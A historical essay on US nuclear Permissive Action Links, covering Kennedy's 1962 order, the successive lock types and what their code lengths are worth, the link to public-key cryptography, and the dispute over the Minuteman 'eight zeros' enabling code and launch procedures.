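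Pender read the Chiefs' paper with some alarm. Its general tone made him feel that units in the field would use their weapons as they saw fit during a conflict, "without awaiting a decision by the President". One official's impression of a document he disliked is weak evidence of what the units would have done, but it helps explain why civilians did not find the Chiefs' assurances very comforting. General Partridge's task force was more sympathetic to Norstad and reported that his units had orders not to fire without specific authority from the American European command. Even so, it recommended prioritizing permissive links because they would strengthen the controls against unauthorized use.

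Reliability was also a worry, since the AEC would be rushing hardware of "development quality" into working weapons. Wiesner thought the equipment was so simple that it would not make the weapons less reliable, and believed most people now agreed.

By the time of the Joint Committee's hearing, the Chiefs had become less opposed to the locks. General Lyman Lemnitzer, speaking for them, accepted that the locks were useful in certain areas but worried about installing them too quickly in others. The engineers had helped a little by changing the name to "Permissive Action Link", which sounded less like a restriction on the armed forces. Bellovin (2004), in slides for a talk, gives the original name as "Prohibited Action Link", while another version has "Prescribed".

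The locks could also give the military some freedom in deploying its weapons. Bellovin explained in his mailing-list post that NATO could not openly plan to abandon the West German frontier, so it had to keep its tactical nuclear weapons with the forward units, where the enemy might overrun them or a desperate junior officer might fire one. Locks made this less risky. They also let commanders spread their weapons out in a crisis so that the enemy could not easily destroy or capture them all.

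The Chiefs' claim about safety and readiness therefore seems too strong. It holds for a weapon that stays where it is, because a lock adds a step before anyone can use it. But if political leaders are willing to release a weapon from a distant depot because it has a lock, the unit may be able to use it sooner. The military also conceded fairly little in 1962. The new warheads were sent out without being held back for the locks, and Kennedy had not ruled out leaving the combinations with American officers in the field.

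The Davy Crockett needed a lock more than most weapons if it was going to the front. Pentagon officials had hoped to fit one, but the locks were too heavy for such a small weapon, according to a State Department memorandum written ten days after Kennedy's order and reported by OpEdNews. Members of the Joint Committee favoured moving exposed weapons further back, so that a local commander about to be overrun would not decide on his own to fire.

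### From the order to installation

On 1 May the AEC's chairman, Glenn Seaborg, had told the Joint Committee that work on the Jupiters could begin that summer and finish by the end of 1962 or the following autumn. Weapons for strike aircraft and for the Sergeant and Pershing missiles would come next.

In March 1963, the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963), also known as NSAM 230, gave the highest national priority to developing locks for NATO weapons. Kennedy gave the same ranking to the Apollo moon landing and several other projects, according to the list of his memoranda published by the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). That the locks needed this ranking nine months after the order suggests that Kennedy's first instruction had not moved the work along fast enough, or that other projects were competing for the same engineers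 and parts.

The procedures for using the locks took longer to settle. On 13 November 1963, Kennedy (1963) approved a process for drawing up safety rules for nuclear weapon systems in NSAM 272. He also asked the secretary of defense and the chairman of the AEC for a summary of the procedures for permissive links, more than a year after his administration had begun funding the hardware.

In his memorandum, Wiesner had given August 1964 as the completion date for the full programme. In July of that year the deputy secretary of defense sent Bundy a modified installation schedule with requirements for 1964, 1965 and 1966, so installation would continue well beyond Wiesner's date. The catalogue entry for the Department of Defense's *Letter to McGeorge Bundy from the Deputy Secretary of Defense* (1964) gives no reason for the change. The original work may have been late, or newly arriving types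 of weapon may also have needed locks.

### Allies, captors and American officers

Historians and engineers still disagree about whom the locks were meant to stop. Bellovin argued in 2004 that the threat was the capture of weapons, especially those in allied hands, and that it "had nothing to do with our own launch officers". France seemed politically unstable, and the Soviet Union found the idea of German access to nuclear weapons extremely threatening. Bellovin also thought Kennedy could never have won Congress's support for the locks by presenting them as a defence against American officers.

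Much evidence supports this. The campaign in Congress for locks grew out of the inspection of allied bases, and Kennedy gave the Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey first priority for locks. The Joint Committee's doubts about locking weapons on American ships fit Bellovin's point about Congress particularly well.

But Bellovin's explanation is too narrow to account for Kennedy's order. Wiesner mentioned unauthorized use by "our own or allied military forces", and Kennedy chose a programme that spent more on American forces' weapons than on the allies'. Bellovin himself described a junior officer who fires a weapon out of desperation in the same post, and he included "rogue (or pressured) U.S. troops" among the threats in his slides, though he called the allies the original motivation.

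Preventing the use of captured weapons also fits poorly as the main purpose of the first locks, because capture was the danger they handled least well. Pender thought in 1961 that a lock would not prevent seizure, and Wiesner wrote a year later that the available equipment could not fully protect a captured weapon. Officials can order a device for a purpose it serves imperfectly, and Wiesner did recommend research on ways to make a weapon destroy itself. But he expected the locks to help at once against unauthorized use by the forces that held the weapons.

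Even the claim that the allies came first is open to some doubt. In February 1961, a few days after Holifield sent his report to Kennedy, Stern and Wiesner discussed the problem with the strategist Albert Wohlstetter and Henry Owen of the State Department. The State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation, February 21, among Wohlstetter, Wiesner, Owen, and Stern* records Stern's view, contrary to the usual account, that awareness of command and control problems in the United States had led to the permissive link. He connected it with efforts to move authority to a higher level in SAC and the Atlantic command, and thought the same principles could apply in NATO Europe. His remark shows that at least one official close to the project had American forces in mind from early on. It does not refute Agnew's account of what he saw on the runway, because several people were thinking about locks by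 then and Stern may have had a different line of work in mind from Agnew's.

Fears that a commander might launch nuclear weapons without authorization had some basis at the Strategic Air Command (SAC). General Horace Wade, who served under General Thomas Power there, later said he had worried that Power "was not stable" and controlled so many weapons. Wade believed that before better controls were introduced, Power could have launched the force under certain conditions and knew he could. Bellovin acknowledges that Power's colleagues had such fears but does not think they were the main reason for the locks.

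Wade's fears show that the danger from American officers was not limited to panicking lieutenants. But they do not explain NSAM 160 very well, because Kennedy's order applied to weapons dispersed to NATO commands, and it did not cover most of the bombers and missiles under Power, the commander who worried Wade most. The best reading is probably that Congress wanted locks mainly because of the allies, while Wiesner and Stern also wanted them for American forces, and that Kennedy's order met both aims within NATO. In August 1963 the Pentagon was still waiting for a feasibility study before deciding whether to put locks on SAC's Minuteman missiles, according to the catalogue entry for the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963).

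## How the coded lock works

### A decoder inside the weapon

The Los Alamos laboratory had a written design for the lock before Kennedy took office. Harold Agnew wrote a memorandum on the need for one, and the laboratory sent it out with a covering letter dated 5 January 1961. An appendix gave the principles of a prototype.

The prototype had two parts, joined by a cable. One was a connector where someone would enter the code, placed within easy reach of the crew, for instance next to an access door. The other was a small decoder in a part of the weapon that was hard to reach. A switch in the decoder kept the arming circuits open. When the decoder received the right signal, the switch closed, and the crew could then arm the weapon in the usual way. Custodians could change the code if too many people had learned it.

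Arming is the stage at which a bomb builds up the electrical charge that will set off its detonators. Agnew's lock acted before that stage instead of blocking the charge on its way to the detonators. A locked bomb would therefore never be fully charged, which would make it safer to be near. The lock also avoided the need for a separate switch for each detonator, and some older bombs had dozens of them.

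The lock's blocking part lay on a path that the weapon needed in order to work, while the part that people touched only carried the code inwards. The prototype's security came entirely from its position, since anyone trying to bypass it would have had to take the bomb apart and put it back together. *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, the slides for a talk by Bellovin (2004), draws a lesson from this for computer engineers, which is to find the one path that every user has to take and put the block there.

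### Sandia's quick lock and Livermore's slow one

A status memorandum published by the National Security Archive (1962) indicates how long that might take. Its writer, apparently General Maxwell Taylor, Kennedy's military adviser, had just visited the AEC's installations and found two groups working on different problems.

Sandia wanted a lock soon. Its engineers had developed a simple combination lock, mainly for the Jupiter missiles in Europe, and expected it to be ready to install in the autumn. It would also fit some other existing weapons. Taylor thought it a feasible guard against deliberate misuse, but it offered no protection against tampering or sabotage, and it would add only two to four hours' delay for an intruder who knew how to take the warhead apart.

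That delay is long enough to stop a pilot on quick reaction alert who decides to take off without orders, but not a government that has captured the base and can wait several hours.

Livermore's scientists tried to guard against an ally who seized a weapon, a disturbed person who tried to fire one, a saboteur who wanted to set one off or disable it, and the theft of a complete weapon. Taylor observed that a device meant to handle all of these had to be complex and would also need a special communications network to get the code to the weapon in time. The Livermore system would take several years to perfect, and engineers could then build it only into new weapons.

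So the weapons already in Europe, which had caused the trouble in Congress, could only have the weaker kind of lock. The new weapons that replaced them would have the stronger kind.

Taylor also found that the scientists were working on their own initiative and had set their own objectives. Nobody had told them how well the locks should perform, how much time they had, which weapons to protect, or who in the chain of command would hold the code. Taylor probably wrote before Kennedy's order of June 1962, which specified which weapons to protect but left open who would hold the code.

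### From combination locks to Category F

The US government has published little about the successive types of lock. The most convenient list is in *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997), on the Nuclear Weapon Archive, a private website. *US Nuclear Weapon Safety and Control* (Elliott, 2005), a student paper from the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, gives more detail. Elliott relied on that website and on Bellovin's research, so agreement among the three is weaker confirmation than it looks.

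The earliest locks were mechanical, with three digits and later four. Custodians could split a four-digit code between two people, half each, so that neither could open the lock alone. These locks allowed unlimited attempts. The AEC had proposed combination locks for some bombs as a stopgap, but according to Bellovin, half of all PALs were still mechanical combination locks in 1981.

Category A locks, for missiles, came in the early 1960s and replaced the dial with an electromechanical switch that electrical signals moved into position. The crew plugged a portable device into the weapon and entered four digits. Attempts were still unlimited. From this, Elliott infers that the designers expected the weapon to stay in fairly safe hands, since a thief would have time to try every number but a rogue officer would not. By 1987 the armed forces had retired or replaced most locks of this type.

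Category B was for bombs. It kept the four-digit code but used fewer wires, which made it practical to enter the code from the cockpit. A crew could now take off with a complete, locked bomb and unlock it in the air. Custodians could also test whether a code was correct, change it, and relock the weapon. Relocking matters after a false alarm, because a weapon unlocked in a crisis would otherwise stay unlocked. Later versions allowed a limited number of wrong tries, then stayed locked until someone reset them.

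Some aircraft lacked the cockpit connection. On the B-1 bomber, ground staff had to unlock the PAL before take-off. Once the aircraft was in the air, control depended on a launch lock, a separate coded switch that prevented the crew from releasing the bomb without a further code.

Category C had a single six-digit code and allowed a limited number of tries. Many accounts leave out Category C, and it may have been a late version of Category B.

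Category D also used six digits, but one lock accepted several codes. Elliott dates both it and Category F to the 1980s. Having several codes eased the choice Wiesner had left open in 1962 between one number for all weapons and a separate number for each. With group codes, a headquarters could unlock a chosen set of weapons with one transmission and leave the others locked. Training codes made the weapon respond as if it were unlocked so that crews could practise the whole procedure, and other codes disabled the weapon.

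Category F is similar but takes twelve digits. The published lists have no Category E.

### What the digits are worth

A worked example shows what the longer codes and the limit on tries added. Its times and limits are assumed for the arithmetic and do not describe any real lock.

If each attempt takes 30 seconds, an intruder could try all 10,000 possible four-digit codes in about 83 hours, and would find the right one in about 42 hours on average. If the lock instead has a six-digit code and locks out further attempts after ten wrong tries, the intruder has a 1 in 100,000 chance of opening it, however much time he has.

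| Code length | Possible codes | Full search at 30 seconds a try | Chance of success in ten tries |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 digits | 1,000 | About 8 hours | 1 in 100 |
| 4 digits | 10,000 | About 83 hours | 1 in 1,000 |
| 6 digits | 1,000,000 | About 347 days | 1 in 100,000 |
| 12 digits | 1,000,000,000,000 | About 950,000 years | 1 in 100 billion |

If the lock allows unlimited tries, adding two digits to the code increases the time needed to try every combination by hand from a few days to most of a year. That delay is more than enough to stop an airman but possibly not enough to stop a state, which could also find a way to enter codes faster than a person can. Limiting the number of tries removes the advantage of entering codes faster.

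The same arithmetic shows a weakness in splitting a code. If two custodians each know two digits of a four-digit number, either can try the 100 remaining possibilities in 50 minutes on a lock with unlimited tries. The split still prevents an impulsive act, but it protects the weapon much less well against the custodians than against a stranger.

All these figures assume a code chosen at random and kept secret. If a well-known story is true, this assumption did not hold for the Minuteman launch panel.

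The figure of 83 hours applies to an intruder who tries the codes one by one. Taylor's memorandum describes an intruder who takes the warhead apart instead, which takes two to four hours. More digits on Sandia's lock would not have delayed an intruder with those skills.

### Why the lock needs a barrier

The coded lock controls an electrical path in the weapon, and a skilled person who reached the components beyond the lock would not need the code. Designers at first dealt with this by putting the lock where it was difficult to reach, and sometimes by giving the parts misleading markings that only the manual explained. They later placed the lock deeper inside the weapon.

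No casing is indestructible, so in 1961 Livermore's scientists began work on a different approach, a weapon that would become unusable if anyone tampered with the lock. By 1964 they had shown that the idea was sound. Wiesner had asked for such research in the memorandum attached to Kennedy's order. Designers later used the idea in the weapons with Category D and F locks, which have a protective skin around the sensitive parts.

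The Department of Defense now distinguishes two features of this sort. An active protection system senses an attempt to reach critical components and automatically damages or destroys them. It is meant for situations where nobody loyal is left beside the weapon. A command disablement system needs a person to start it, and disables essential components without violence. It lets a custodian who is about to lose the weapon make it useless first, if he acts in time. Neither system is installed on every American weapon.

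Accounts differ, at least in wording, on how much protection the barrier gives. By 1987 some specialists believed that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set off one of the newest weapons without the code. Bellovin wrote in 2004 that it did not appear possible to bypass Category F. Officials claim less. The Department of Defense described coded devices in its 1996 manual as a way to "delay" deliberate unauthorized acts. The Department of Energy's current order, *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons*, approved in August 2026, defines use control as "precluding or delaying" an unauthorized nuclear detonation.

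The cautious wording is probably the better guide for planning, because officials have to cover old weapons as well as new ones and nobody outside the laboratories can test the stronger claim. A delay is also valuable if someone uses it to recover the weapon. The Department of Energy's order requires measures to help recapture and recover lost or stolen weapons, and these measures only make sense if the lock holds until searchers arrive.

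Tamper protection and a limit on tries can also disable a weapon when nobody is misusing it. A tired crew might enter the wrong number too often, or a fault might trigger the protection. Accounts differ on how serious this would be. The Nuclear Weapon Archive describes a lockout that lasts until someone resets the lock, while Bellovin describes a weapon that permanently disables itself. They may be describing different models. In the second case the weapon has to go back to the factory, so an error during a war would make it unusable for the rest of the war.

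### Accidents are a different problem

In January 1966 an American B-52 bomber collided with a tanker aircraft over Palomares in Spain, and four hydrogen bombs fell from it. There was no nuclear explosion, but the conventional explosive in two of the bombs went off on impact and spread plutonium over a farming village. Elliott reports that the clean-up removed more than 1,400 tons of soil. A coded lock would have made no difference, because it is designed to stop unauthorized people from using a bomb, and nobody had been trying to use these.

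Engineers guard against such events with barriers and special switches that keep stray electricity away from the detonators. Such a switch, called a "strong link", responds to only one pattern of long and short electrical pulses and locks up if it receives any other. According to the Department of Defense, modern safety requirements call for two strong links with different patterns, so that one flaw should not defeat both. A person must supply the first pattern as evidence of intent to use the weapon, and designers may not store that pattern in the weapon. The second pattern comes from sensors that recognize the expected flight.

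The parts that fail early in a fire are called "weak links". A capacitor that the weapon needs in order to detonate can serve as one, and it should be dead well before the heat can damage the barrier or the strong link. (Neither kind of link would have kept the plutonium in at Palomares, which calls for explosives that do not go off on impact. These are heavier and take up more room, so some warheads still do without them.)

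A strong link is easily confused with a PAL, since both keep a circuit open until the right signal arrives, but only the PAL depends on keeping that signal secret. A strong link's usual pattern has 24 steps with two possible values each, which makes about 16.8 million combinations, many more than a six-digit code allows. Bellovin found that the government does not classify the pattern. Secrecy is unnecessary because the pattern only has to be one that an accident, such as a lightning strike, is unlikely to produce. A PAL's code must be secret because it has to stop a thief, who could look up a published one.

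Elliott treats the strong links as a form of control too, and thinks it is "effectively impossible" to use a weapon without the proper PAL codes and the unique signals. Most of that protection seems to come from the PAL codes. The unique signal's pattern is unclassified, so having to supply it may slow down an intruder who doesn't know it but cannot keep out one who does.

PALs and strong links need different ways of entering information. A PAL code has to be short enough for a headquarters to send and a crew to type. Safety engineers concluded that a keyboard was unsuitable for the strong link's signal.

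### Did the order lead to public-key cryptography?

Jim Frazer, a retired chief cryptographer of the US National Security Agency, said at a 1993 conference that Kennedy's order, NSAM 160, was the basis for the agency's invention of public-key cryptography in the 1960s.

In older forms of cryptography, the sender and receiver share one secret key, so anyone who can check a message can also forge one. In public-key cryptography, the owner has two keys, one that he keeps private and one that he can give to everybody. He uses the private key to add a digital signature to a message. Other people can check the signature with the public key but can't produce it, so he can't easily deny later that it is his, a property called non-repudiation. A weapon lock that checked signatures would need to contain only the public key, so someone who captured the weapon and took the lock apart would not learn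 how to sign a valid order.

Public key cryptography is usually credited to Martin Hellman of Stanford University and two graduate students, Whitfield Diffie and Ralph Merkle, who published the idea in 1976. In 1997 the British government revealed that its own cryptographers had secretly discovered it earlier. If Frazer's claim is right, the NSA also had the idea before Stanford. Bobby Inman, a former NSA director, had made a similar claim without substantiating it, according to Peterson (2013) in *Nuclear Weapons, Permissive Action Links, and the History of Public Key Cryptography*, a report on a lecture by Bellovin.

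Gus Simmons, whose retirement from Sandia the conference was celebrating, agreed with Frazer about NSAM 160. But a few minutes earlier, Simmons had said that he learned of public-key cryptography from Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American*. Writing to a mailing list that November, Bellovin (1993) asked why Simmons, whose own field was nuclear command and control, hadn't known about it if the NSA had developed it for this purpose. Secrecy within the government might explain that, though it would mean that the NSA had kept the invention from one of the people best placed to use it.

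A colleague of Bellovin's then got the order and Wiesner's memorandum partly declassified. The released text doesn't mention public keys, but in *secret history of the development of PK crypto*, Bellovin (1997) found a hint of them in the word "deter". Wiesner had written that the equipment would "certainly deter" unauthorized use by the forces holding the weapons. Bellovin took this to mean that people would want to know afterwards who had ordered a bomb's use, which is what non-repudiation provides.

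This is too strong a reading of the word. Wiesner was talking about the equipment available in 1962, combination locks and electromechanical switches, which could not sign or record anything. The devices' weakness against a unit with plenty of time better explains the word. Someone at the NSA may have read the same sentence and begun to think about signatures, but this is a guess that no document supports.

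The locks themselves provide no evidence for this either. In 2004, Bellovin acknowledged that he had found no requirement for public-key cryptography in PALs and no sign that they used it. Their six- or twelve-digit codes are far too short for any known public-key system. Engineers built a prototype public-key PAL in the late 1980s, but the government never deployed it. By 2004, Bellovin had turned to narrower possibilities. The need to authenticate the arming code may have led the NSA to digital signatures, which the British had not invented, or the problem may have been how to put a secret key into a lock without sending it openly.

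The claim relies on what two well-informed men said at a conference, and one of them had not known of the invention. Frazer was in a position to know, and the order may well have led the NSA to consider how a weapon could recognize a genuine command, but there is no proof that it produced public-key cryptography.

### What is secret and what is inference

The lock's purpose, its general place in the arming sequence and the broad differences between the types are public, but the internal mechanism of the modern locks and the details of how a weapon detects and responds to tampering are not. When Admiral Gerald Miller testified to a House subcommittee in 1976, he repeatedly declined to be more precise because the material was highly classified. Ross Anderson's textbook chapter *Nuclear Command and Control* notes that a surprising amount of nuclear security know-how has nevertheless become public.

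The United States offered the technology to the Soviet Union in 1971, so the secrecy does not seem to be aimed mainly at other nuclear powers. A group without bombs of its own has the most to gain from knowing how the lock on a stolen bomb works.

Much of what people repeat about the inside of a PAL comes from Bellovin, who presented it as hypothesis. He has never held a security clearance, and he ended his 2004 talk by saying that he still did not know "anything definite" about how PALs work. He reasoned largely from the much more open literature on strong links, guessing that PALs used similar principles. He proposed that the early locks contained rotors like those in wartime cipher machines, and that newer ones use a microprocessor, perhaps with part of the firing instructions encrypted. The accounts of violent self-destruction that Elliott passes on are also hypotheses, as he says himself.

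Bellovin guessed that the lock interrupted the high-voltage path to the detonators. He later obtained Agnew's 1961 memorandum, which partly supports this. The prototype did work by withholding electrical power, but it acted a step earlier and prevented arming. This evidence only concerns a prototype that is more than sixty years old.

### Locks in today's weapons

Elliott compiled a table of the American stockpile around 2005, mostly from unofficial sources. Three versions of the B61 bomb for fighter aircraft had Category F locks, the most advanced type. Cruise missile warheads and the B-2 bomber's bombs had Category D locks. He listed the locks on land-based and submarine-launched ballistic missile warheads as "unknown". If the table is right, the longest codes were on bombs that a fighter pilot could fly away with, the kind of weapon that had worried Holifield's subcommittee.

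Official descriptions are vaguer but more recent. The Department of Defense reports in its handbook, revised in 2020, that most modern American PAL systems include a "multiple-code coded switch". Most systems therefore now accept several codes, which was the main new feature of Category D. The Department of Energy, which designs and builds the weapons, still lists a manual on the codes for "Permissive Action Link (PAL) Equipped Weapons" among the references in its August 2026 order.

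The same order requires Department of Energy staff and contractors to secure the supply chain against parts with "malicious content that could override or degrade" use control. In 1962 the danger was an intruder at the weapon, but the department now also has to consider someone who interferes with a component before it reaches the weapon. Inspectors who examine weapons from the stockpile must verify that nobody has altered the use-control devices. The protective features must work from the earliest practicable point in a weapon's assembly and stay in place until the latest practicable point in its dismantling.

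Digital parts are the reason for much of this. The order's previous version, the Department of Energy's *Security and Use Control of Nuclear Explosives and Nuclear Weapons* (2024), lists firmware, processors, memory devices and programmable chips among the technologies that need checking. An engineer in 1962 could open a combination lock and see whether it was sound, but an engineer checking a chip has to rely far more on tests and on whoever made it.

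Both versions also require protection against "denial of authorized use", the department's term for an unauthorized act that stops a weapon from working when the president has ordered its use. Interference with a lock could cause this as easily as it could allow unauthorized use. The 2024 definition also included acts that only create a perception that the system is not functioning properly. The department dropped that clause in 2026, although a false belief that the lock is broken may delay a crew as long as a real fault would.

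## Minuteman crews and the code of eight zeros

A code protects a weapon only from people who don't know it. The most famous accusation that an American command ignored this is that SAC used eight zeros as the code for enabling its Minuteman missiles, and that every crew knew it. SAC kept these long-range missiles in underground silos from 1962. Two officers in a buried launch control centre were in charge of ten missiles some distance away. To fire one, they first had to "enable" it, so that it would accept a launch command, and then turn their keys to send the command.

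### Blair's claim and the Air Force's denial

Bruce Blair was a Minuteman launch officer in Montana in the early 1970s and later became a well-known scholar of nuclear command. In *Keeping Presidents in the Nuclear Dark* (2004), Blair described a conversation with Robert McNamara, who had been secretary of defense under Kennedy and Lyndon Johnson. McNamara said he had personally made sure that the Minuteman force was fitted with special locks, which he considered essential. Blair told him that the locks were there but everyone knew the combination. McNamara replied that he was "shocked, absolutely shocked and outraged" and demanded to know who had authorized it.

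According to Blair, SAC had quietly chosen the zeros because it worried less about an unauthorized launch than about a lock that might delay an authorized one. The crews' checklist included a step to confirm that nobody had accidentally dialled any digit other than zero into the panel. McNamara's outrage is fair evidence of what he had believed in the 1960s, but it can't confirm what the code was because he had just heard it from Blair.

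The story spread widely only in 2013, and the House Armed Services Committee then asked whether it was true. Dan Lamothe reported the military's answer in Foreign Policy in January 2014. According to Nextgov's summary of his report, *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014), the military told Congress that a code of eight zeros "has never been used to enable a MM ICBM" (a Minuteman missile). Blair (2015) quotes the same sentence with "enable or launch" in place of "enable".

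A popular blog post, Commonplace Fun Facts' *The Nuclear Launch Code* (2020), gives more of the military's answer: a crew must first enable the missile, and two separate launch centres must then command it to launch, using codes that the centres do not store. The blog is a weak source for the history, since it says the European locks were finished by September 1962, when the work had barely begun. It also quotes Jeffrey Lewis, an arms control specialist, who judged Blair "correct about the major historical narrative". Lewis was referring to SAC's general resistance to technical safeguards, so his remark does not confirm that the code was eight zeros.

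### The manuals of 1973 and 1978

Blair replied to the Air Force in March 2015 with extracts from its own technical manuals. In the version in force from June 1973, the launch enable panel has eight small wheels for entering a code, and "under normal conditions" the wheels stay at 00000000. To enable the missiles, a crew member turned a switch on the panel 45 degrees. This was step 5 of the launch checklist, which had no step for dialling in a code.

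In a manual dated March 1978, the wheels rest at a different setting, "P7" repeated six times. A new step, 16A, requires a crew member to insert an "unlock code" before turning the switch. Blair says this is the first reference to unlock codes in a series of manuals going back to 1962.

The manuals are the best evidence in the dispute because the Air Force wrote them decades before it began. Blair doesn't mention, however, that their designations show the 1973 manual is for the Minuteman II and the 1978 manual is for the Minuteman III, so the difference between them might be due to the missile rather than the date. SAC's official history for 1977, which he also quotes, removes most of this doubt because it describes a plan to replace the panels.

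Blair's accounts differ on the number of digits. He originally said eight, but in the film *Countdown to Zero* he described a device that took twelve, according to We Are The Mighty's *The US nuclear launch code during the Cold War*. He may have confused the panel with a later one, whose resting setting has twelve characters. The 1973 manual supports his original figure.

### Was 00000000 the code?

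Blair and the Air Force may both have been telling the truth about the zeros. In the 1973 manual, turning the switch makes a "secure code for enable command" available to a second panel, which transmits it to the missiles. "Secure code" would be an odd name for eight zeros printed in an unclassified manual. It seems more likely that the equipment held a secret number, which the panel released when set to zeros.

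SAC's history fits this reading well. According to the passage Blair quotes, SAC had to end each launch centre's "independent launch capability" by "removing the launch enable code" from the centre. A technician could remove a code stored in equipment, but not one that every officer in the centre knew by heart.

There is some evidence the other way. The wheels were labelled "code insert", and Blair maintained that the missiles would not have responded to a launch command without the zeros. Perhaps the panel combined the number the crew dialled with a stored number, and zeros left the stored number unchanged. This is a guess, but it would explain why a stray digit mattered and why later crews could dial a real code into similar wheels.

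If a stored code was involved, the Air Force's statement is literally true, since no crew would have enabled a missile with a code of eight zeros. But the crew could release the stored code whenever they liked, and so could an intruder who captured the launch centre and knew the procedure, so the lock restrained neither. A stored code would have been more secure than eight zeros only against someone outside the centre, such as a saboteur who reached the cables to the silos and knew how to imitate the centre's signals, because he would have had to steal the code rather than guess it.

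The rest of the military's answer is harder to defend. The centres do not hold the enabling codes now, but by SAC's own account they did until the late 1970s. Blair complained that Congress was told crews needed an outside code in the 1970s as well as in later decades, with no hint that anything had changed in 1977. What Congress was told is correct for the last years of the decade but misleading about the earlier years Blair had described.

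### Why SAC changed the panels

In a 2004 column, Blair gave the impression that he had helped to get the locks activated. After leaving the Air Force in 1974, he urged the service, first by letter and then through intermediaries in Congress, to consider how terrorists might seize control of a launch. In *The Terrorist Threat to World Nuclear Programs*, Blair and Brewer (1977) argued that the United States had a clear policy towards other nuclear states but no doctrine for preventing nuclear terrorism. Blair's column then states that the locks "were activated in 1977". Bellovin accepted the connection and called the official reaction "apparently swift".

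SAC's historians gave a different reason, saying that SAC wanted to let launch officers sleep. The Association of Air Force Missileers' *The Minuteman Missile Combat Crew Member* traces the problem to the start of the Minuteman force, when crews served for 24 hours and one of the two officers could "rest" (people avoided the word "sleep") on a bunk in the launch centre. In 1965 the Air Force forbade this in certain Minuteman systems because of concerns about nuclear safety. It added a third officer to these crews so that one could sleep in a bedroom above ground. A couple of years later SAC went back to crews of two, with two crews taking turns underground during each tour of 36 to 48 hours.

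This required a lot of officers, and they disliked it. Craig Manson, a former missileer interviewed for the National Park Service's *Missileers*, remembered the forty-hour tours as "really draining". If one crew could stay underground for 24 hours and take turns sleeping, SAC would need fewer people. Nuclear Companion's *Rapid Execution and Combat Targeting* puts the eventual reduction in crew members at a third.

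A sleeping officer can't watch his partner, so the two-person rule would lapse for several hours of every shift. SAC's remedy was a programme called Rivet Save. Technicians would remove the enabling code from the launch centre and install a new panel, which could enable the missiles only after the crew entered an unlock code. That code would arrive in the launch order, so an officer who took his sleeping partner's key would still lack the code.

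Sources differ slightly on when this happened. The Park Service dates the return to 24-hour shifts at Ellsworth Air Force Base in South Dakota to July 1977, while the missileers' association dates Rivet Save to 1978. Both dates may be right for different bases, since SAC had 1,000 missiles in groups of ten, and so about a hundred launch centres to convert.

The evidence points much more strongly to crew sleep than to terrorism as the reason for the change. SAC's historians recorded that reason in 1978, and Blair relied on their account in 2015 without mentioning his own warnings. SAC is also very unlikely to have designed, bought and begun installing new equipment within months of reading an academic article. Blair's letters were early enough to have had some influence, but nothing he cites shows that they did. His claim that crews had slept on duty "all along" in violation of the rules is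 probably also too broad, since one officer had permission to rest in the first years.

SAC had long feared that a lock would delay a launch. The new arrangement needed no extra message, because the launch order, which Blair compares in length to a tweet, included the unlock code. Wiesner had made much the same point to Kennedy in 1962, and SAC acted on it fifteen years later, when doing so would reduce the number of crews it needed.

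### A launch lock outside Kennedy's order

Blair called the Minuteman device a permissive action link. A few months later, Bellovin objected that it was a launch lock because it controlled the missile and not the warhead, and said he was "a bit puzzled" that so respected an expert had confused the two. Blair seems to have accepted the distinction later. His review of Eric Schlosser's *Command and Control*, *MAD Fiction* (Blair 2014), expanded on Schlosser's statement that the coded switch unlocked the missile and not the warhead, without disputing it.

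The correction barely affects Blair's main point, and Bellovin agreed that Blair had been right about the danger of capture and the Pentagon wrong. But it does limit how far anyone can generalize from the zeros. Commonplace Fun Facts says SAC set the locks Kennedy ordered in June 1962 to zeros, and Nextgov reports a claim that the Air Force violated the spirit of that order. However, NSAM 160 did not cover missiles in American silos, and in August 1963 the Department of Defense postponed its decision on permissive links for Minuteman. The zeros are therefore no evidence of how carefully anyone kept the codes for the bombs in Europe.

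The postponement also casts doubt on the usual dates. According to Nextgov, the press reported that the zeros were in use from 1962 to 1977. The first Minuteman crews went on alert in October 1962, during the Cuban missile crisis and ten months before the Pentagon postponed its decision, and their equipment apparently had no digits.

Mitch Cannon, a retired Air Force chief master sergeant, describes the early system in the University of Arkansas Press' *Launch Control Equipment Building and Launch Control Center Walk-Through Description* (2016). The launch centre sent a continuous tone along a cable to each silo, and the missile stayed safe while the tone continued. To begin a launch, the deputy commander flipped a switch for each missile, which stopped the tone. A broken circuit would presumably have stopped it too. When the Air Force modernized the centres in the late 1960s and early 1970s,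 it kept the old switch panel for reporting faults.

| Period | How the crew enabled the missiles | What they needed from outside |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Minuteman I centres, from 1962 | Flipped a switch for each missile to stop its safety tone | Nothing |
| The panel in the 1973 manual | Left the wheels at 00000000 and turned one switch | Nothing |
| After Rivet Save, 1977–1978 | Dialled in the unlock code, then turned the switch | The unlock code in the launch order |

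Blair's knowledge of the panel dated from the 1970s, and the manual he relied on first came out in June 1969, after McNamara had left office. His statement that the code stayed at zeros through the worst crises of the Cold War goes beyond this evidence. It is probably wrong about the Cuban crisis, when crews apparently needed no code at all, though the missiles were no better locked then than if the crews had known the code.

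### What a crew could have done without orders

The enabling step was only one of several barriers to a launch, and getting past the others took more people. We Are The Mighty therefore greatly overstates the danger when it claims that one deranged launch officer could have started a nuclear war.

At the start of a shift, both officers put their own padlocks on a metal box that held the two launch keys. If an order came, they opened the box, checked the message against the authentication codes inside, took the keys and strapped themselves into their chairs. After enabling the missiles, they had to turn their keys at the same moment, in switches too far apart for one person to reach both.

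This produced a single "launch vote". Five launch centres shared a squadron of fifty missiles, and a missile normally needed votes from two of them to launch. Crews in the other centres could block a launch with an "inhibit" switch on the commander's panel. Under a safety rule, the switch's plastic cover normally stayed open so that the commander could reach the switch at once.

Blair describes an exception in his review of Schlosser's book. The system had a timer in case an attack destroyed most of the centres. A single vote would launch the whole squadron when the timer ran out, at least thirty minutes later, unless a surviving crew vetoed it. Blair wrote in 2014 that this was still the case. In *The myth of the big red button*, an article from an Air Force public affairs office, Wiese quotes an officer as saying that "one crew can't launch by themselves". That seems true only if another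 crew is alive and alert enough to veto the launch.

Before 1977, four officers in two centres, acting together, could probably have launched missiles before anyone stopped them. Two officers in one centre would have had to wait at least half an hour and hope that none of the other four crews vetoed the launch.

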